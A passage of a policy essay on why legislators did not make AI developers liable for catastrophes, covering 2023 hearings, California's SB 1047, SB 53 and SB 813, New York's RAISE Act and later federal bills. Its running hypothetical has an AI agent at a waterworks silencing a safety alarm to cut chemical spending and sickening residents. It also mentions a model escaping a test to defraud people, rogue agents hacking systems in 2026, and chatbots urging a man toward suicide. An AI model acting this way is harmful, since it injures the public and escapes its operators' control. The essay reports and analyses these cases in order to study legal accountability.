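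Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms, disclose them, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators might have to pay with their own money. He doubts such changes would be enough without regulation.

The scholarship on catastrophic liability was immature in 2023, and parts of it still are. But more research might not have persuaded the people who objected. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil reported that most objections to his proposals came from people who doubted either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals could pass. He thought few disputed the proposals' merits, assuming the danger was real. Weil is not a neutral judge of his critics, and Trout and Ramakrishnan have both since challenged him on the merits. Even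 so, a better formula for damages would not have persuaded a legislator who thought the bill could not pass.

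## Was liability politically unsuited to 2023?

A legislator in 2023 had several reasons to doubt that a liability bill would pass. Most of that year's AI policies came from officials who had no power to create a right to damages. Technology companies disliked lawsuits, senators disagreed with one another, many people thought existing law was good enough, and AI had not yet caused a disaster. Only some of these reasons amount to opposition, since a president who cannot change accident law may have no objection to changing it.

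### The limits of a president's powers

State judges and legislatures make most American accident law. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that there is no general federal common law, so federal courts also apply state rules to ordinary accidents. Congress can override those rules by statute, as it did for nuclear accidents, but a president cannot do so alone. The Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it held that only Congress can create a private right to sue under federal law.

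Biden therefore needed an existing statute that gave him the power he wanted. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the reports on training and testing. The Act lets a president make factories fill military orders before others, and demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Some critics thought that applying it to AI models stretched it too far, but the Act did mention reports.

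The Act gives a president no comparable power over private claims. Its main provision on damages protects companies from having to pay damages for anything they do to comply with an order under the Act. For example, a manufacturer can use this defence if it delivers late because it had to fill a military order first.

Biden had weaker options. He could have tried to require AI companies that sell to the government to carry insurance, since presidents have some control over the terms of federal contracts. He had already used that power to set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, though appeals courts later disagreed about whether he had gone too far. He could also have asked Congress to act, as he did for data privacy, another subject on which he could not create new rights himself. Chris Lewis, the president of the consumer group Public Knowledge, who wanted a privacy law too, told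 senators that the administration had made the need for one clear in the executive order. Biden made no similar request about paying for AI accidents, so his lack of power cannot fully explain his silence.

### Promises and declarations

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 were weak in a different way because people harmed by AI would have had trouble enforcing them in court. A court generally enforces a promise as a contract only if the parties meant to be legally bound and each gave something in return. Even then, someone outside the contract can sue to enforce it only if the parties intended it to benefit them. The Federal Trade Commission could have treated a broken public promise as deception, but individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

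The White House and the companies could in theory have signed a binding contract that named accident victims as beneficiaries. But the companies would have had far more reason to refuse such a contract, and the administration had no statute it could use to make them sign.

Governments can create liability by treaty, but making a treaty takes much longer than holding a summit. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its oil. Governments then negotiated a convention, adopted in November 1969, that made shipowners strictly liable for oil pollution up to a limit and required the owners of larger tankers to carry insurance. It took effect in 1975. Even after governments ratify such a treaty, many countries, including Britain, have to pass their own legislation before a victim can rely on it in court.

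The governments at Bletchley had two days and were not negotiating a treaty. They could have agreed to start work on one covering liability, but they would have needed to settle who would pay, how much, and whose courts would hear the claims. It was much easier to agree that developers had a responsibility for safety.

### What the companies told Congress

Industry's resistance was uneven, though it is better documented than the White House's reasoning. On 16 May 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the industry (rush transcript in Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman told the senators that government regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech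 Failures* (2023).

When a senator asked him for specific rules, Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency to license the most capable models. He did not include liability. Fortune (2023) reported that Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", by which she meant rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Hawley distrusted agencies because he thought companies tend to capture them, and suggested giving injured people a federal right to sue instead. Altman answered that he thought people could already sue OpenAI, and that clearer laws would be good. Marcus thought lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers rich and would be too slow to deal with many of the harms that concerned him.

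Altman was right that ordinary accident law applied to his company. His answer was also convenient, because it accepted liability in principle without conceding that Congress needed to add to existing law. Nobody in that exchange discussed a harm too large for OpenAI to pay for.

The same subcommittee questioned Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on 12 September. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), Smith praised the senators' framework and urged them to "go forward as you have recommended". The framework included a private right to sue, so he nominally supported one. But in his oral testimony he said almost nothing about damages, except that some obligations would be work for the courts. He used "real accountability" to mean having to get a licence before releasing a model.

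Smith also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, including the water supply. A brake might have stopped the agent at the waterworks before anyone fell ill, but Smith did not discuss who should compensate the residents if the brake failed.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that people who make, use or sell AI products "are responsible for their conduct". He added that laws already governed many uses of AI. He also dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction. If he was right, special rules for catastrophe would be unnecessary. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog gave the clearest support for liability at the hearing. He called audits, assessments and certifications half measures, and argued that a checklist was "no substitute for meaningful liability when AI systems harm the public". He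 recommended the theory of defective design, which the waterworks resident might use against the developer.

### The industry's case at the Senate forum

The trade groups were more openly hostile two months later, at the forum where Arnold presented the scheme for strict liability. Gary Shapiro ran the Consumer Technology Association, which had more than 1,300 member companies. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association*, Shapiro (2023) wanted legal guidelines that would "shield AI innovators from frivolous and unfounded lawsuits" and deal with real risks rather than "theoretical or exaggerated scenarios". He thought courts had handled earlier technologies well and that product liability law could cope with AI. He warned that new burdens might give China an opening.

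Shapiro accepted that legislators should routinely review product liability law. But his association's plan for AI regulation included safe harbours that could have protected companies from some claims partly because they had certified themselves, or paid someone else to certify them, as following an accepted standard.

Daniel Castro (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed in *AI* that liability makes businesses account for the cost of the harm they cause, and that good liability laws "can spur consumer-friendly innovation". He wanted operators, the companies that deploy AI systems, to be liable, because the developer of a general model cannot foresee the risks of every application.

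Under Castro's rule, the resident would sue the water company. That makes sense if the harm came from the instruction to cut spending on chemicals, since only the water company knew what its agent would control. It makes less sense if the harm came from the model's tendency to silence an alarm, because the developer could have tested for that and every customer would inherit it. The water company might also be unable to pay, as Arnold warned of small deployers.

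Lewis took the opposite view from Castro at the same forum. He thought liability should rest with developers and with the platforms that deploy their models, because sometimes nobody else has access to the model, its training data and its test results. Yet he admitted that Public Knowledge had no comprehensive proposal. He suggested that Congress first look for an existing liability rule to fit each harm, and give judges guidelines for dividing responsibility between developers and deployers.

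Stu Ingis, chairman of the law firm Venable, favoured self-regulation and warned that badly designed liability could have a "chilling effect on AI and innovation". In *Statement of Stu Ingis, Chairman of Venable LLP* (2023), he praised Biden's order, the G7 code and the Bletchley principles for focusing on managing risk, and hoped Congress would take a similar approach. This is good evidence that people who advised industry were comfortable with measures that left out liability.

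It is not evidence that industry caused the omission, because Ingis, Shapiro and Castro spoke on 8 November, after governments had issued all three of those texts. Their statements could have influenced the senators' roadmap of May 2024, but nobody can establish from the statements alone that they did. Companies also lobby in private, so the public record may understate their influence.

### The Section 230 bill

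Congress had a liability bill before it in 2023. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies*, 2023). According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have removed Section 230's protection for claims over conduct that involved using or providing generative AI.

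On 13 December, Hawley asked the Senate to take the bill out of the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The debate took up a small part of a day devoted mostly to defence and immigration (Congressional Record, 2023). Hawley described one chatbot that had encouraged a man to kill himself, which he then did, and another that had urged a journalist to leave his wife. He argued that Johnson & Johnson had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued it, and that parents should have the same power over AI companies.

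Ted Cruz, a Republican like Hawley, objected. He was the most senior member of his party on the Commerce Committee, which had not debated the bill or heard any witnesses on it. He contrasted the bill with the Senate's last successful change to Section 230, a law on sex trafficking that had gone through committee, gained 70 co-sponsors and passed with two votes against. He also warned that America was in a race with China, and noted that investors had put $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, more than 14 times what had gone into Chinese AI companies.

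Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once preferred letting people sue technology companies to finding a thousand ways to regulate them. Cruz replied that he was "quite open" to using liability, as long as it was targeted at particular harms. He thought "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company would be bad policy. He proposed no specific AI liability rule apart from his long-standing idea of withdrawing Section 230 protection from companies that censor speech.

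Opposition outside the Senate extended beyond industry. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had written to Senate leaders that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The technology industry group Chamber of Progress thought the bill would expose the makers of autocorrect and photo-editing tools to lawsuits (*Sen. Hawley fast tracks bill to strip generative AI of Section 230*). The trade association NetChoice had made a similar complaint about autocorrect and search engines when the senators introduced the bill (*Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*).

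The bill would have changed less than Hawley suggested. He told the Senate that every technology witness he had asked that year agreed Section 230 did not cover AI. If they were right, his bill would mainly have confirmed existing law. It would also have done nothing about liability for most of the catastrophes Arnold listed, because few of them depend on published content.

Cruz's objection shows there was disagreement, but one senator can block unanimous consent even if the other 99 are in favour. Some of the opposition was also specific to this bill. A civil liberties group worried about online speech might not object to strict liability for poisoned water. A much stronger bill would probably have met more resistance from companies, but the Senate never voted on one.

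Other senators thought Congress was not ready to legislate at all. Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of 2023, and told the September hearing that there would certainly be some regulation. But John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said there that most senators knew little about AI beyond a general impression that it could make life much better or worse. He expected "baby steps", and wanted to start with a rule that people must know when a machine has generated the content they see.

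### The older fight over tort reform

Cruz's remark about trial lawyers is part of a dispute that began long before AI policy. Since the 1970s, business groups, insurers and doctors have campaigned for "tort reform", meaning laws that limit lawsuits or the damages courts can award. Trial lawyers and consumer groups have opposed these laws. Republicans have generally supported tort reform, and Democrats have generally opposed it.

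In 1996 a Republican Congress passed a bill to limit punitive damages in product liability cases to $250,000 or twice the victim's compensation, whichever was greater, but President Clinton vetoed it. Under that limit, the 40 residents in the milder waterworks accident, who together lost $10 million, could have received at most $20 million in punitive damages. A scheme for near misses would need $9.9 billion. Weil was therefore asking for awards hundreds of times larger than the bill would have allowed.

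When Congress has made special liability rules for a new technology, it has often reduced liability. Shapiro gave two examples at the forum, Section 230 and a 1998 law that protects online platforms from some copyright claims. Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957. In 1999, when businesses feared that old software would misread the year 2000, Congress passed the Y2K Act in advance of the expected failures. The act limited punitive damages against small companies and made most defendants responsible only for their own share of the harm.

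This history helps explain why a senator might hear "liability for AI" as a request from trial lawyers. But the only direct links between it and the debates of 2023 are Cruz's remark and, to a lesser extent, Shapiro's warning about opportunistic lawsuits. The old party lines also fit 2023 poorly, because the Senate's most insistent advocate of lawsuits against AI companies was a Republican, Hawley.

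### Confidence in existing law

Many people who accepted liability in principle wanted to see what existing law could do first. Altman, Dally and Shapiro took roughly this position, and so did Lewis, who had no obvious interest in protecting developers. Castro predicted that fears about AI and privacy would fade partly because courts would clarify how current rules applied. The British government went further and used its white paper to postpone a decision on liability.

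The record therefore supports this explanation well. There were also respectable arguments against legislating early. A legislature that writes a rule early may choose the wrong defendant. It may also define AI badly, as NetChoice and Chamber of Progress accused Hawley and Blumenthal of doing. Courts can adjust a rule as they learn from real cases.

At the September hearing, Blumenthal answered the claim that existing law was enough by pointing out that general laws on airline and drug safety had not removed the need for specific rules on cars and medical devices. His argument is even stronger for catastrophes, since courts act only after somebody has been hurt. Those who trusted existing law were mostly discussing fraud, privacy, defamation and dangerous products, for which the defendant can often pay. They seldom discussed trillion-dollar disasters or claimed that existing law would work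 for them.

### A danger without victims

In Kingdon's account, a disaster can convince officials that a problem needs attention. By the end of 2023, AI had no equivalent of the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. Hawley had described individual victims, while Bengio and Altman were worried about disasters that had not happened.

A visible disaster can help a stalled liability law pass. Congress had argued about a comprehensive law on oil-spill liability since the 1970s without passing one. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. The spill made delay much harder to defend, although the dispute was no simpler, and 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The act raised the limits on tanker owners' liability and required owners to prove that they could pay up to those limits.

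Congress has also written liability rules before a disaster, as it did for nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug. In both cases the affected industries wanted the law because it limited what they could owe. AI developers had no comparable reason to press for strict liability or compulsory insurance in 2023, since investors were already funding them generously without a limit on liability.

It is still an inference that the lack of a disaster hurt liability's chances. No senator at the September hearing gave it as a reason to leave liability out, and governments adopted many other measures against AI catastrophes without waiting for one. Testing and reporting may have needed less political pressure because they cost companies less and do not depend on an injured person to start a case. A liability bill usually has victims to speak for it, and in 2023 nobody could testify that a frontier model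 had caused a disaster in their town.

### Who could have acted?

These explanations apply to different institutions. The table separates what each could do from the reasons it gave.

| Institution | Could it create a new right to damages? | Reason on record for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden | No | None in the order |
| China's central regulators | No; basic civil law is for the national legislature | None in the measures |
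| G7 and Bletchley governments | Only by treaty or through national laws | None in the texts |
| British government | Yes, through Parliament | The issue was complex and changing quickly |
| US Congress | Yes | On Section 230: no committee work, harm to innovation, trial lawyers |
| European Union | Yes, and it agreed to one for defective products | On strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI: left for later review |

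Five of the seven texts of 2023, counting the White House commitments, came from the institutions in the first three rows. Their lack of suitable powers is enough to explain why they created no new claims in these texts, but not why they didn't recommend any, as Biden did for privacy.

The other institutions had the power to act, and they cited caution about timing and concern for innovation more than opposition to making developers pay. Even Cruz accepted targeted liability. But the senators who talked about suing AI companies in 2023 wanted to target deepfakes, censorship and harm to children rather than catastrophes.

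## Did legislators adopt liability once the proposals had been worked out?

Congress, California and New York did not give victims of an AI catastrophe a new right to damages, even after the research on liability improved. If unfinished research was the main obstacle in 2023, legislators should have begun to adopt liability as that research appeared. Weil's framework, RAND's guide to existing law and the insurance study Weil wrote with colleagues all came out in 2024. Over the next two years, American states passed several laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress introduced bills. California's legislature came closest to creating a new right to damages, with a bill whose author had started work before most of the research existed.

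### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The text that both houses passed that August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm", or of materially helping someone else to cause one. Critical harms were:

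- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

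Arnold had given the Senate forum a similar list three months earlier, but proposed strict liability where Wiener chose reasonable care. Under Wiener's third category, a court could judge a model that acts on its own. In the waterworks accident, it would ask whether an engineer who silenced the alarm to save money would have committed a crime. The accident might still not have counted as a critical harm, because it caused only $50 million of losses and the bill did not define "mass casualties".

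California's attorney general could have sued to enforce the duty, seeking damages, punitive damages, an injunction and a civil penalty. The penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could have reached 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations.

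The state could therefore have penalised a developer after a near miss. Suppose the model behind the waterworks agent took $500 million of computing power to train, and 40 residents fell ill. If the developer had carelessly ignored a risk of critical harm, it could have owed a penalty of up to $50 million, even though no critical harm had occurred. But if the chance of a near miss was 1 in 100, it would have taken an award of $9.9 billion to make the developer account for the whole risk. Punitive damages would not have made up the difference, because the bill allowed them only under California's ordinary rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. Weil's scheme depends on removing that kind of requirement.

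Wiener's bill did address two ways developers might escape paying. It would have barred a developer from making customers take over its liability as a condition of using its model, so the water company could not have ended up paying for the damage in this way. It would also have let a court make a whole group of companies pay if the group had structured itself to avoid liability, for example by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. This would have stopped developers from making themselves judgment-proof on purpose, but it would not have helped with a developer whose entire group was worth $10 billion, because the bill did not require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

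### What the legislators removed

LegiPlex, a legislative database, has a draft from the spring of 2024 that was harsher on developers in several respects.

| | Spring 2024 draft | Version passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When the state could seek a penalty | After any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the computing power |
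| Damages | For "persons aggrieved" | Recipient not stated; punitive damages added |
| Court orders named in the text | Deletion of the model, full shutdown | Injunctions in general |
| Help for injured people's own lawsuits | Model jury instructions | None |

Neither version gave the waterworks resident a new claim of her own. She could still have sued for negligence, and under the spring draft a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have proposed jury instructions for such cases. Jurors would have considered how thorough the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans. The instructions would have made the vague standard of reasonable care more specific before the first trial.

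Wiener cut the division from the bill in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division's three most important duties moved to an existing agency. Jury instructions were not among those duties, but the bill kept similar factors as a guide to reasonable care.

Wiener also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. According to the think tank Brookings, reasonable assurance probably demanded more of developers, but reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent, so the change made the bill less rigorous and more predictable. It also brought the bill close to existing negligence law. The bill changed accident law mainly by allowing the state government, with its resources, to sue developers.

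Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In July the company had asked legislators to give up most enforcement before any harm occurred and rely on deterrence instead. So not every developer simply opposed liability, since this one preferred it to supervision. But that preference is convenient for a developer that worries about very large disasters, because penalties after the event are weakest when the company cannot pay them. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction in advance.

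OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the changes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His stated reasons concerned which models to regulate rather than who should pay for harm, so they do not show that he thought the liability provisions were underdeveloped. He may also have had other reasons, since the companies had lobbied hard.

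### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The attorney general enforces the bill's civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's digest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, a fiftieth of the penalty for a near miss in the example above. SB 53 dropped the provision that would have let the state claim damages for a catastrophe.

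New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximums down to $1 million and $3 million. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows the attorney general to sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or makes false statements.

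California and New York therefore chose disclosure requirements backed by modest fines. For a developer with $10 billion of assets, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of those assets. An injured person would still have to prove negligence or a defect to receive compensation.

### Certificates in exchange for immunity

California's legislators also considered protecting developers from lawsuits in return for safety checks. Matthew Scherer had proposed such a trade in 2016, with certified companies liable only for negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed giving developers more protection. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promoted the idea in California.

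Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. While the developer held a certificate, nobody could sue it in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this safe harbour if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew the certificate because the developer had broken the rules.

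Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a body's licence for negligence, and every company it had certified would then lose its protection. That gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax body. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so could expose several frontier developers to lawsuits at once.

The resident in the waterworks story could sue a certified developer for mere carelessness after the original accident, because nobody misused the agent, but not in the version with the blackmailer. Ball wrote that OpenAI probably should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people on the internet. His safe harbour would therefore not have protected a developer from claims over an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion.

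Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company. Ball thinks negligence law would set no sensible limit on AI developers' liability, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse. He compares the developer to someone who finds and sells spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the apes do with it.

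The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a telephone company carries calls without hearing them, whereas a developer decides how its model answers and can train it to refuse. Ball also notes that many of the protected industries are heavily regulated. His precedents therefore support immunity only if certification is similarly demanding.

Ball also had practical objections. Roughly half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good reason to prefer other ways of compensating people, but it matters less for preventing harm. He also expected claimants to pursue the richest company rather than the most blameworthy one. For example, the Chinese AI agent Manus ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he thought Anthropic would be the easiest target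 whatever its share of the blame. He feared too that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months in their race with China.

### What survived in SB 813

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, put a broader version of the trade into a California bill in March 2025. Under that draft, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a complete defence unless it had committed intentional misconduct. Ball's safe harbour covered only misuse and did not protect reckless developers, whereas McNerney's would also have defeated the resident's claim in the original accident, even if the developer had been reckless.

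The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's legal protection an "immunity shield" and warned that immunity removes a reason to act carefully and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The committee's staff also found that a body applying for the power to certify would audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifying body. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers, who are rarely allied, both opposed the bill. The committee still passed it 10–0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

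Legislators then weakened the protection. A draft summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave certified developers only a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The resident could have overcome it by showing, for instance, that the developer knew its agents disabled alarms. Legislators removed that presumption too when they redesigned the bill in January 2026.

Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state designates expert auditors but does not require developers to hire them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law contains no immunity or presumption.

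Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a lawyers' commentary, says this phrase is unclear but a court may count an audit in a developer's favour. Courts already give weight to industry practice, so the resident's jury might well have heard about an audit even without the law. The law also does not specify which side the evidence should help. If the auditors had warned the developer about silenced alarms and it had ignored the warning, their report would be some of the resident's strongest evidence.

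### Bills to widen or narrow liability

In Congress, Hawley kept pressing to let people sue AI developers. In September 2025 he and Richard Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act, two weeks after parents told a Senate subcommittee about children who died following conversations with chatbots. The act would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Injured people could sue, individually or as a group, as could the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general. Businesses that deploy an AI system could also be liable if they misused it.

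Under the bill, the resident would no longer have to argue about whether a model is a product, which was one of the changes Arnold had requested. The bill does not address harms too large for a developer to pay for. The victims who could speak in support of it had been harmed by chatbots, not by a catastrophe.

In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that combined liability with limits on state law. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and would be jointly and severally liable with deployers when both had contributed to the harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a claimant would not have to prove that a safer one existed. In return, the draft would displace some state AI rules, though the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects many of them to survive (*Proposed Senate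 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026).

Among state bills, a 2025 Rhode Island bill came closest to the strict liability that Weil recommends. It would have made developers liable to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be negligent or criminal if a human did it, and that its user neither intended nor could have anticipated. The waterworks resident's case fits that description well, because an engineer who silenced the alarm would have been at least negligent, and the water company had asked only for lower spending on chemicals. The bill did not pass that year.

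Other legislators wanted to narrow liability. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the developer's system to serve a client, provided that the developer has published technical information about the system and has not been reckless. The professional would remain responsible for mistakes.

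Illinois' SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed in the spring of 2026, would do the opposite of what advocates of liability for catastrophes want. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless might therefore owe damages after an accident that seriously injured 40 people but nothing after one that seriously injured 200.

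### Federal preemption

Congress could also undo whatever the states adopted. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower plan on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that for three years the plan would displace state laws on how developers build AI models, but not those on how people use them. Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315).

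The federal rules would come from the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Existing state laws impose similar duties. Preemption could matter more for liability, because a state law like the Future of Life Institute's template bill, which imposes strict liability for training a model, arguably regulates how developers build models. Arnold had asked for a savings clause in every federal AI statute to prevent this kind of dispute.

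*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### After the agents' break-ins

The intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave advocates of liability a recent example of frontier models causing harm that nobody had asked for, which they had lacked in 2023. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

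Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, followed with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer that knew or had reason to know its agent could hack would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards. A business that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage.

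Unlike most accident law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims of hacking recover the cost of investigating an attack and repairing their systems. But it rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so making developers liable under it would be a substantial change.

Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison as well as damages. The threat of prison could influence executives even if their company could never pay for a catastrophe, but like damages, it works only if courts survive the event.

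*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. Hawley explicitly linked his bill to the attacks. But he had been trying to open AI companies to lawsuits since 2023, so the attacks probably did more to shift his proposals from chatbots to agents than to persuade him that developers should be liable.

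The executive branches responded differently. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives injured people no claim to compensation. In California, Governor Newsom ordered officials on 18 September to get advice on four measures, none of which concerns compensating victims: placing auditors inside frontier laboratories, checking developers' safety reports, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and wider incident reporting.

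### What changed besides the research

Liability fared worse than disclosure in these years, even though both faced the same governors and companies. This is hard to explain by immature research alone, since legislators in 2024 had complete texts and removed or weakened the parts about damages.

However, the comparison is based on very few decisions. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, then within a year of the Bletchley summit California would have had a law allowing the state to claim damages for an AI catastrophe, and the research would look more influential. The research was also still unfinished, as Weil acknowledged.

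Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so even a well-drafted federal bill would have had poor prospects. That December, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His presidency cannot explain the veto of SB 1047, which a Democratic governor issued before the 2024 election.

The politics may soon change again. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues report that later that month the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for liability rules, compulsory incident reports and a government power to stop dangerous deployments. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about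 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him.
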